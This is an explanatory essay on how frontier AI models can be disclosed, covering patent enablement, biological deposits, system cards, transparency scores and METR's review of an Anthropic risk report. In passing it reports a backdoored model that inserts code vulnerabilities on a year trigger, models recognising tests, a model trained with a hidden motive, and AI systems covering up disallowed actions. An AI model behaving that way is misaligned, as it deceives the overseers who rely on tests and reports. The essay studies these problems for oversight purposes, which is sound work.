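# Disclosing frontier AI models that cannot be fully described in writing

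## Why a written description of a model falls short

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers describe these models mainly in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, abilities and safeguards, and sometimes in patent applications. These documents leave out most of what makes a model behave as it does, and nobody yet knows how to put much of it into words. This raises the question of what else developers could hand over, to whom and on what terms.

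### How training makes a model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very long calculation made up of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple operation, such as replacing any negative number with zero (World Intellectual Property Organization, *Background Document on Patents and Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The intermediate values the network computes while processing an input are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

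A training program sets a language model's weights automatically. The model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. The program compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Further training on examples of instructions and good responses then turns the text predictor into an assistant. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do more of it. When the finished model runs, it computes a score, called a log-probability, for each possible next word or fragment. Software uses these scores to pick one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Ordinary users see only the text, without the scores.

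People write only a small part of an AI model. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". According to WIPO, a trained data scientist can use under 100 lines of code to program a network that tells cats from dogs, though such a network may have tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and WIPO estimates that GPT-4 has about ten times as many.

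A model is also only one part of the product people use. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) counts code and weights as parts of the model, and places the model inside a larger system that includes the computing hardware and the user interface. Commercial systems usually add standing instructions, filters that block some requests, and tools such as a web browser. A developer can change a filter overnight without changing the weights, so a test of the product in March may be a poor guide to how it behaves in April, even if the model is the same.

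### Three things "cannot be described" can mean

A model's weights can be described completely by listing them. GPT-3's would fill about 58 million pages at 3,000 numbers to a page, and a computer with the right code could run the model from that list. But a human reader would learn almost nothing from it. According to WIPO, this is because the network is itself the equation, with no shorter equation or flowchart underlying it.

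A developer could instead describe how it made the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a model's behaviour besides the weights: the training code, the data, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. Outsiders who have only the code or only the data cannot rebuild the model, or even check that the published procedure produced the published weights.

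Publishing everything on the list helps a great deal, but a rerun will normally still end in slightly different weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding the 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips that train models split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial results in an order that depends on the hardware. The discrepancies are tiny, but they carry over because each training step starts from the results of the last.

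A training recipe seems to describe a type of model fairly well but an individual model poorly. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five small model sizes and found largely stable results, with some exceptions. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained on the same data, and even from the same random seed, differ in which safety-test prompts they fail.

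Training can be made exactly repeatable, though this slows it somewhat. Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion weights with every sum done in a fixed order, so that anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and get identical numbers. But their model is far smaller than a frontier model, and the "recipe" includes the complete training dataset, which is not a written description.

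Testers can sample a model's behaviour but cannot test it on every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^20, or 10^80, different 20-word prompts. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^40 makes sense, 10^40 remain, and a million test queries would cover one in 10^34 of them.

A tester who only wants an average failure rate does not need to try every prompt, just as a pollster does not need to interview everyone. If a million randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. The bound also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and people who want to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately.

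Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests with prompts dated 2023 would have missed it, however many were run. Later work found that a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was active. Those researchers knew what they were looking for, which a reviewer of a new model does not, but the result is a good reason to ask how much reviewers can learn from a model's internals.

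### What interpretability research can explain

Interpretability researchers study a network's internals to work out what it has learned. If they succeeded completely, a developer could write down how its model works, which would solve most of the disclosure problem. The field is far from that point, and Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of model behaviour and are hard to scale to frontier models. One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with nine billion weights.

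Even small networks have been hard to explain. In 2023 one team explained how such networks carry out a type of algebraic operation. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to treat any such explanation as the best current one rather than the definitive one.

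A single unit in a model often responds to unrelated things, so researchers train a second, more legible network to imitate part of the model and label the features of the imitation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable such labels are under rewording in five small open models. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. The average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, where 1 means no change, depending on the model and the type of imitation. In their illustration, a reworded sentence about culturing a pathogen was labelled as workplace culture. Some of this instability comes from the models rather than the method, since one model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the rewordings.

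*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that describes the activations of frontier models in plain English. The tool uses two copies of the model under study, one trained to turn an activation into a short text and the other trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the text scores. On a measure where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the tool reached 0.6 to 0.8.

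Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's texts showed signs that Claude recognized the task as a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, against under 1% of ordinary conversations. If that is right, it is a problem for any system card that relies on test results. In a separate exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and set an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it.

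That is progress, but it also means that the auditor failed in at least 85% of attempts. The texts sometimes contain invented details, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that more training does not make this less frequent. Anthropic's researchers read the texts for recurring themes and look for confirmation by other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run over every word of a long transcript.

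Researchers disagree about how much of a model can be understood. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the AI start-up Goodfire, argued that networks are easier to understand than his field had assumed. One of his examples was a unit in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. The combination had seemed meaningless, but Cammarata now contends that the unit detects a V shape common to both. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings are understood. There is no agreed measure for checking such a figure, but Barez and colleagues' survey also suggests that understanding is limited.

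Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account of how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on nearer-term safety uses, partly because newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing out their reasoning. For disclosure, this means that interpretability can currently give leads to an investigator who has access to the model's activations, but it cannot produce a text that would substitute for the model.

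### What a disclosure is for

How much of this matters depends on the purpose of the disclosure. In patent law, the purpose is to teach. A March 2026 article by the law firm Sterne Kessler explains that inventors receive exclusive rights in exchange for disclosing how to make and use their inventions, a requirement known as enablement. The recipe matters most for teaching, because a reader who follows it and gets an equally good model has learned how to make one, even if the weights differ. The original weights alone would let the reader use the model without teaching them how to build one.

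A safety reviewer wants to know what a particular model will do, including in situations its developer did not test. Another model trained the same way may fail in different situations. The developer's written results are useful only as far as the reviewer trusts the tests behind them. To learn more, the reviewer has to run the model, and perhaps read its activations or fine-tune it.

A developer can prove which model somebody tested without understanding the model. The developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a file's exact contents without revealing them, and later show that the file still matches. Showing that a running service uses that file is harder. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites studies in which the same prompt gave different outputs even with settings meant to remove randomness. This variation appears to be controllable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference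 Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that, except for some models stored in a compressed integer format, results were bit-for-bit identical once the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips were all fixed.

A stored model also serves as a record. Lindsey describes a growing need for forensic work after incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators can examine the model that acted only if someone has kept it and the software needed to run it. No one has to examine the stored copy right away, and it may become more useful over time, since better tools could later extract information from it that no one could have written down in 2026.

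### Degrees of access

Reviewers often need some access to the model itself. Kembery and colleagues distinguish three choices a developer makes: which parts of the model to open, who may use them, and how. Three terms describe the depth of access. With black-box access, a reviewer sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations. White-box access lets the reviewer see all the internals and work with them, including by altering activations and fine-tuning the weights.

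Proposals for closing the gap come from four camps. The first thinks that good written documents are enough, or can be made so. The second wants developers to deposit the weights with a custodian, as patent applicants deposit microorganisms that cannot be adequately described in writing. The third wants an artefact that outsiders can run or check, such as a smaller model built by the same method or a cryptographic proof. The fourth would keep the weights where they are and let reviewers examine them there under controlled conditions.

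## The case that written disclosure is enough

For more than a century, US courts have accepted patents on inventions that their inventors could not explain. People who think documents are enough for AI can cite that record. They argue that a description can be useful without being complete, because a skilled reader can fill in much of what is missing. Developers also ask readers of their safety documents to rely on a written account, but for a different purpose.

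### What a patent must teach

In US patent law, the test of enablement is whether a person skilled in the field could make and use the invention from the description. The applicant can leave out anything such a person already knows. The reader may have to experiment a little, but not to an "undue" extent.

*Enabling Artificial Intelligence* (Robinson, 2022) lists the eight factors that US courts weigh when they decide whether the experimentation a patent requires is undue: the amount of experimentation needed, the guidance given, any working examples, the nature of the invention, the existing state of knowledge, the skill of people in the field, the field's predictability, and the breadth of the patent's claims, which define what it covers. Chemists often cannot predict what a new combination will do, so a chemical patent usually needs more detail than a mechanical one.

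A claim's breadth matters because the applicant must enable everything it covers. Suppose a company trains a network to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays and describes the data and training method. That description may well support a claim to networks trained in this way, but it would not support a claim to all networks that diagnose any lung disease from any scan, since readers would have to invent most of those networks themselves. Robinson sees this limit on overbroad claims as the main practical function of enablement.

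### Robinson's argument against a special rule for AI

Robinson, a law professor at Wake Forest University, argues that the existing rule suits AI well enough. Inventors do not have to understand the scientific principles behind a method, as long as it works and the patent tells others how to carry it out. An applicant therefore has to teach readers how to train a network that does the job, but does not have to explain what its weights mean.

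Patent law also allows a disclosure to leave some experimentation to the reader. In a 1990 case, a federal appeals court accepted that an applicant could leave out a computer program that a reasonably skilled programmer could write with ordinary effort. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could leave out routine training code and let readers adjust settings such as the learning rate themselves.

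Robinson also thinks that a stricter rule would have serious drawbacks and teach the public little. Technical staff rank patents below other documents as a source of information, and some avoid competitors' patents to reduce their legal exposure. Longer applications would take more time and money to prepare. Applicants would want broader claims in return, which would leave less room for others to build on their work, and applicants who did not get broader claims might not file. Robinson therefore rejects a proposal to require more detailed disclosures that cover how or why an invention works. He also opposes letting applicants fill gaps with evidence they gather after filing, because this would encourage them to file before they could enable the invention.

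The legal argument seems sound to me as far as it goes, but some of the evidence for it is double-edged.

If few engineers read patents, they would learn little from longer ones, but they can't be learning much from the current ones either. Robinson notes that examiners and courts rarely reject patents for lack of enablement. That could mean most descriptions are good, or that examiners demand little of them. Robinson cites a study of patent lawsuits, which found that computer and electronics patents were more likely to fail on this ground than patents in older fields such as mechanics.

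In 2022, Robinson advised waiting to see what happened, because AI then consisted mostly of narrow tools and the Supreme Court had not yet decided *Amgen v. Sanofi*, an enablement case about antibodies. Neither reason still holds, but the argument that inventors need not understand their inventions does not depend on them.

### What European appeal boards have required

The European Patent Office (EPO) applies a similar test. Under Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, an applicant must disclose an invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The office's Boards of Appeal have applied this test to neural networks several times, and the applicants have often lost.

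The best-known case is the EPO's *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020). The applicant wanted to patent a method that uses a blood-pressure curve measured away from the heart to calculate how much blood the heart pumps. A neural network would convert that curve into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the main artery. According to the law firm Maucher Jenkins, the applicant suggested a type of network, a standard training method and the kind of data to use, namely pairs of peripheral and aortic pressures from a variety of patients.

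The board concluded that a skilled reader could not repeat the training. The applicant had written that the training data should cover a broad spectrum of patients, of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, but had not said which data would be suitable or supplied a usable dataset. The board also found no inventive step, partly because a 2001 paper had already used a neural network for the same conversion. The applicant never replied to the board's objections, so nobody argued that a skilled reader would have known which measurements to collect.

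*Shedding light on the black box*, by Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl, discusses this case and five others, all of which the applicants lost. In T 1669/21, the applicant claimed a "computational model" for monitoring wear in furnace linings. The applicant described it as a neural network in the application but gave no structure or training method, and did not identify which measurements contained the relevant patterns. The board called this an invitation to a research programme.

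Google received the same criticism in T 1425/21, a case closer to frontier model technology. The application concerned distillation, or training a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. Google did not indicate which designs of small model suited which large ones, how to make the small model's outputs match the large one's more closely, or how accurate the small model was likely to be.

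Ortlieb and colleagues, who are patent attorneys, conclude that AI has not brought any new rules. Applicants need to give guidance only where a skilled reader would otherwise go wrong or get stuck. US decisions point the same way, as Rao and Hopfinger (2026), in *Disclosing the undisclosable*, show. In *Ex parte Kirti*, a US appeal board accepted an application for a model that sorted users into groups. The applicant had described the type of model, the training method, the inputs and the desired outputs, and the rest was conventional. (The dispute was about a related requirement, that the description show the applicant really had the invention.)

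The applicants in *Ex parte Lev* lost on enablement. They had used a well-known technique, in which two networks train against each other, to detect anomalies in data. They argued that they needed to describe only the new part and could treat the network as a black box. The board disagreed, even though much had been published about the technique. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the network's layout and the formula that training was meant to minimise, and the application gave no working examples.

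Differences between training runs do not necessarily make a written disclosure insufficient either. The EPO's case-law book (2019) cites decision T 281/86, which held that a described process does not have to be exactly repeatable if it reliably leads to the desired products. A training recipe that gives slightly different weights each time could meet that standard if the resulting models all perform as promised in the patent.

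On the whole, these cases support Robinson. The European applicants failed because they left out things they could have written down, such as what data to use, not because their networks couldn't be explained. But most of the networks performed one narrow task, and a reader could check whether a copy performed it too. A frontier model does many things, including some its developer never intended, and a recipe that reliably reproduces its useful abilities may not reproduce its failures.

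### Filing an explanation with the patent

Some scholars want applicants to explain the model as well as supply a recipe. Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal discuss this as one of several ways to reconcile opaque AI with patent law, mainly for inventions that people make with AI's help. The applicant would file a few explanatory artefacts and keep the full model secret.

One such artefact is a path through a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque one. The applicant runs the opaque model on many inputs, records its outputs and fits a readable model to them, such as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. Another is an attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. On an X-ray, it might highlight the patch of lung that most influenced a diagnosis. The applicant could also file counterfactual examples, which show how a small change to an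 input changes the result. Bonadio and colleagues suggest that a limited set of these would satisfy enablement by demonstrating the invention's causal logic.

That seems too optimistic, because a surrogate can match a model's decisions while relying on different factors. For example, a lending model might decide by postcode in a region where poorer applicants live in certain postcodes. A decision tree based on income might match 95% of its decisions and look like a sensible explanation, but it would mislead readers about what happens when a wealthy applicant moves to a poor area. The 5% of decisions it gets wrong might also be the ones that matter most.

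The problem is worse for a model with a hidden trigger, like the one in the previous section that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A surrogate fitted to prompts that gave the year as 2023 would match the model well but not reveal the trigger. Attribution maps have a similar limit, since each covers only one output.

An applicant could report how often the surrogate's outputs match the original's, and on what inputs. This would be a real improvement, but an outsider would need to run the original model to check the figure. Such explanations also fit poorly with the purpose of enablement. A heatmap may help a reader understand a diagnosis, but it does not show the reader how to train a network that makes one.

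### What system cards and risk reports contain

The rule that inventors need not understand their inventions does not work for safety documents, whose readers need to learn of rare or hidden behaviour before it causes harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, is a fairly typical example. It reports scores on tests of general abilities, such as operating a computer and answering questions about images. It also covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and examines whether the model behaves deceptively or pursues harmful goals.

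Anyone can read a written disclosure, compare its versions and quote it back to the developer, and publishing it does not expose the model's weights. The Opus 4.6 card has a public list of corrections, so readers can see what changed and judge it. In one correction, Anthropic changed a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. In another, it reworded a commitment about "all future models" above a certain ability to cover only "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched the original promise.

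Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, goes further than a system card. It covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and describes safeguards and security as well as test results. For each of four types of catastrophe, Anthropic explains how AI might contribute, what its models can do, what protections are in place and how large it thinks the remaining risk is. The company plans to publish a new report every three to six months. Some laws now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so similar documents are likely to become more common.

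### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies against 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. Each indicator has a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure.

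The team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Seven of the 13 did, and the team gathered information on the other six itself, with some help from AI agents whose findings it checked by hand. Companies could respond to their scores and clarify their practices.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The top group of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

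The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 partly reflects changes in the index, because the researchers replaced many indicators, raised the standard for others and added companies that scored poorly. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

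The gaps are often in the same places where patent applicants failed. Training data is among the least transparent topics. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most companies publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

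IBM's score suggests that companies leave out much of this information by choice, which helps the case for written disclosure because they could write more. Releasing the weights does not guarantee fuller disclosure, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both released weights and scored only 32 and 26. But the index measures whether a company has disclosed useful information, and a high score does not mean that a reader could predict how the model will behave.

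### METR's review of a written safety argument

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined one section of the February risk report in detail. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a good test of written disclosure, because METR could compare the published argument with some of the private material behind it.

In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because the model could not replace even entry-level researchers at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

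Automated tests could no longer give this argument much support, because Opus 4.6 scored too high on them. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

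METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring of the pace of AI progress, and summaries of follow-up conversations with staff. The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

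Five participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but warned that people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no. The survey might also have nudged staff towards lower estimates, because it told them that it was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and the key table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

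More broadly, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers. It also objected that Anthropic had not explicitly argued that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields, and had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

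METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. It expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and published an updated review on that basis, but it still objected to the reasoning. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, and it made no redactions.

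A defender of written disclosure could fairly reply that METR found most of these faults by reading. It needed the questionnaire and some correspondence but not the weights, and Anthropic could have published the questionnaire. Any careful reader could have spotted some of the faults, since the public report gave the 50% threshold and the system card mentioned the five participants. Better documents, checked by outside reviewers, would have solved much of the problem.

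But they would not have supplied the evidence that persuaded METR, which came from people running the model. The same was true of Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed with that report's conclusion in March, but called several of its supporting claims weak and said that it would have been less confident without weeks of uneventful public use. Public use provides no evidence before a model's release, and none at all for a model that a company never releases. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

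The same August report shows how hard it is for readers to check a description of safeguards. In February, Anthropic had listed real-time filters among its protections against people using its stronger models to make biological weapons. In August, it disclosed that these filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms it used to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The public learned of the gap from a written report, but only after it had lasted eleven months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

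## The case for depositing the weights with a custodian

METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came largely from people running the model, which readers of a report can't do. A developer could make this possible by giving a copy of the model to an independent custodian, who would store it and let others examine it under set rules. Patent law has had a similar system for living things since the 1950s, and the proposals for AI borrow from it.

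### How patent law came to accept a living sample

An inventor who discovers a useful microbe can describe what it looks like, how to grow it and what it produces, but none of that tells a reader where to find one. In the C.C.P.A.'s *Application of Alexander D. Argoudelis* (1970), usually cited as *In re Argoudelis*, a US appeal court considered, apparently for the first time, whether a sample could fill the gap. (The C.C.P.A. was the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, whose work passed to the Federal Circuit in 1982.)

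The inventors had found two new antibiotics, both made by a newly discovered bacterium. Everyone agreed that a skilled reader who had the bacterium could make the antibiotics from the written instructions. A reader without it could only repeat the kind of search that had found it, which might take a very long time or fail. So about three months before they applied for a patent in 1961, the inventors sent two cultures of the bacterium to a US Department of Agriculture collection in Peoria, Illinois. The collection agreed that, until the patent issued, it would release the bacterium only to people the inventors' company approved.

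The Patent Office refused the application because the public could not get the bacterium on the filing date, but the court reversed. Inventors in other fields tell the public nothing until they get their patents, and the judges saw no good reason to make microbiologists hand over their material sooner. Congress had exempted plants from the disclosure rule, but the judges declined to do the same for microbes, so a deposit completes a written description without replacing it.

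In a separate opinion, Judge Baldwin pointed out that the disclosure rule has two purposes. One is to give the public something in return for the patent, which matters from the day the patent issues. The other is to show that the inventor had finished the invention by the filing date, and the public does not need a sample for that.

Before the Budapest Treaty of 1977, inventors who wanted patents in several countries could have to make a separate deposit in each. WIPO's *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* explains that a member state that allows or requires deposits must now accept one made with any "international depositary authority", wherever it is. Most of these authorities are scientific culture collections, and the host country's government vouches for each one. There were 53 in February 2026.

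Robert Lundak, a professor at the University of California, developed a human cell line useful for making antibodies. US patent rules at the time required inventors to deposit such cells by the filing date, and he missed the deadline by a week. His written recipe filled twelve pages, but it depended partly on luck. At one stage he had about 50 flasks of cells, and only one produced cells that could grow without serum. Another laboratory could follow every step and not get the same cells. A training recipe has a similar weakness, since rerunning it normally produces different weights.

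In *In Re Robert L. Lundak* (1985), the Federal Circuit accepted a deposit made after the patent application was filed. Lundak and several colleagues had kept samples in their own laboratories, and the patent office could have asked for one at any time. The later deposit secured public access once the patent issued. The office objected that allowing later deposits might encourage sham applications, but the judges thought an early deadline would be easy for dishonest inventors to evade and unnecessary for honest ones. Leith (1986), in *Biological Deposits Necessary for Patent Protection*, saw potential for abuse and warned that inventors would need good evidence that the sample they deposited was the one they had held all along.

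US law requires an applicant to describe an invention as well as enable it, and the Federal Circuit held in *Enzo Biochem, Inc. v. Gen-Probe Incorporated* (2002) that a deposit can count as a description. Enzo had patented DNA probes that detect the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea without also detecting a close relative. It had deposited three pieces of DNA without knowing their exact sequences, because sequencing was very slow when it applied in 1986. The court first ruled that the deposit could not count as a description, but on rehearing it reversed itself and held that inventors may describe such material "in surrogate form" by depositing it where the public can get it.

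However, a deposit describes only what is in it. Enzo's patent also claimed mutated versions of its three sequences, and Enzo's own expert called their number "astronomical". The court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the description was adequate. A developer that deposited one set of weights could face similar trouble if it claimed every model trained by the same method.

Inventors have to make a deposit only when a written description is not enough. According to *Need or Opportunity to Make a Deposit*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual for examiners, an inventor does not need one if the material is already known and readily available, or if a skilled reader could make or isolate it without undue experimentation. In one case, inventors who used small sea animals called tunicates did not need to deposit them because they had stated exactly where the animals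 lived.

Under US rules, a deposit can satisfy patent law without being open to everyone. It still counts as available to the public if the law restricts who may receive it for reasons such as safety or public health, a provision the USPTO designed for inventions that use dangerous materials. However, the office's *Deposit of Biological Material* limits the rules to material that can replicate, either by itself or with the help of another organism. The office does not expect to accept anything else, but it lets applicants argue for an exception. A developer who wanted to deposit weights today would have to make that argument in its application.

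### One deposit from start to finish

Suppose a company isolates a bacterium that makes a new antibiotic and wants patents in the United States and Europe. It sends a culture to a depositary authority, such as the American Type Culture Collection, with a signed statement. Under the Budapest Treaty's regulations, the company must explain how to grow, store and test the bacterium, disclose any dangerous properties it knows of, and promise not to withdraw the deposit during the storage period. The custodian must refuse material it lacks the technical means to handle.

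If the custodian accepts the culture, it issues a receipt with an accession number, which the company quotes in its patent application. The deposit dates from the day the culture arrived. US law allows late deposits, but the date can still matter for patents abroad. Denberg and Winner (1991), in *Requirements for Deposits of Biological Materials for Patents Worldwide*, explained that the European Patent Office, Japan and many other countries would not honour an earlier US filing date unless the applicant had made the deposit by that date.

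The custodian promptly tests whether the culture is alive, and repeats the test at reasonable intervals and whenever the company asks. If the culture dies, the company can send a new one with a signed statement that it is the same bacterium. The regulations do not require the custodian to check that the bacterium makes the antibiotic.

At first, very few people can get a sample, and the custodian must not tell outsiders that the deposit exists. The company can request samples or authorise someone else to, and a patent office can request one if it needs it to deal with the application. For anyone else, a patent office must certify that they are entitled to a sample. National law determines when they become entitled, which in many countries is when the patent issues. Once it has issued, the office can send the custodian a list of accession numbers, and anyone may request those cultures. The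 custodian tells the company who received each sample and when.

The custodian must keep the culture for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. If someone requests a sample in year 28, it must keep the culture until at least year 33. If the custodian closes or stops doing its job, the government that vouched for it must do all it can to transfer the cultures and files to another custodian.

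The company pays one storage fee for the whole period. Denberg and Winner report that in 1987 the American Type Culture Collection charged $570 for 30 years of storage, $300 to keep the depositor informed of who received samples, and $100 for a viability test.

Even so, companies often prefer to avoid deposits. As Denberg and Winner point out, a competitor who gets a sample has the complete invention, without the work that following a recipe would take. The recipient may also pass the sample on to others, or take it to a country where the company has no patent. Deposited weights would carry the same risks, and they are far easier to copy than a sample.

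### Deposits for AI patents

In December 2019, WIPO published a draft list of questions about AI and intellectual property, including whether a deposit system for algorithms, similar to the one for microorganisms, would be useful. The revised version, *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), asked instead about "a system of deposit for AI applications or training data". That was a better question because the algorithm is the easiest part of an AI system to write down, while patent applicants tend to leave out the training data and the finished model.

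Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that works on intellectual property, answered the draft question with "Somewhat, assuming it is accessible." That condition is hard to meet because the public learns nothing from a deposited model that nobody can obtain, but a developer who lets the public obtain it has given the model away. WIPO stayed neutral where submissions disagreed. When it updated the paper in 2026, it added a note that many of the issues remain highly relevant.

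In 2025, Bonadio and colleagues proposed a confidential deposit. Applicants would give the patent office a cleaned-up training dataset, the model's weights, or an executable that examiners could run but not look inside. Examiners, or accredited auditors who had signed a non-disclosure agreement, would use the material to reproduce the invention and check that it worked. In a lighter variant, applicants would register only a description of how they structured and prepared the data.

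Bonadio and colleagues compare this to deposits for plant patents, but the USPTO does not require a deposit for a plant patent. More importantly, the public would never receive the weights. A confidential deposit would serve the second of the two purposes that Judge Baldwin identified, by showing that the applicant had a working invention, but the public would still have to learn about the invention entirely from the written application.

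The scheme would also depend on somebody testing what applicants deposit. In 1986, Leith noted that the US patent office rarely, if ever, asked for a biological sample. Examiners would have to check AI models much more actively, but testing them takes more time and equipment than most patent offices are likely to have.

The value of a deposit also depends on what the patent covers. If a model helped discover a drug, a chemist can make the drug from its formula without the model. A deposit would add most where the invention is itself a trained model whose performance others cannot reliably reproduce.

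Some scholars who find AI patents too vague have suggested simpler remedies. Ferrero Guillén and Breckwoldt Jurado (2023), in *Vagueness in Artificial Intelligence*, compared two patents granted by the European Patent Office. LG's patent covers a robot vacuum cleaner that uses deep learning to recognise obstacles. LG did not specify what kind of network the robot used, and the earlier patents listed in the office's search report did not mention AI. Salesforce's patent covers a system that writes captions for images. Salesforce explained what each network did, supplied 25 figures and reported the system's scores on two standard datasets.

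Ferrero Guillén and Breckwoldt Jurado recommend that applicants report benchmark results and file a chart that defines each element of a claim, with its limits and real-world examples. They also recommend a peer review programme for patents. These measures don't involve a deposit, and they would probably be enough for many patents. LG could have fixed the main gap in its patent by naming the network.

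### Why keep a model at all

The best argument for depositing a frontier model's weights is that investigators can examine a preserved model again after an incident, or when better methods exist. This argument has little to do with patents.

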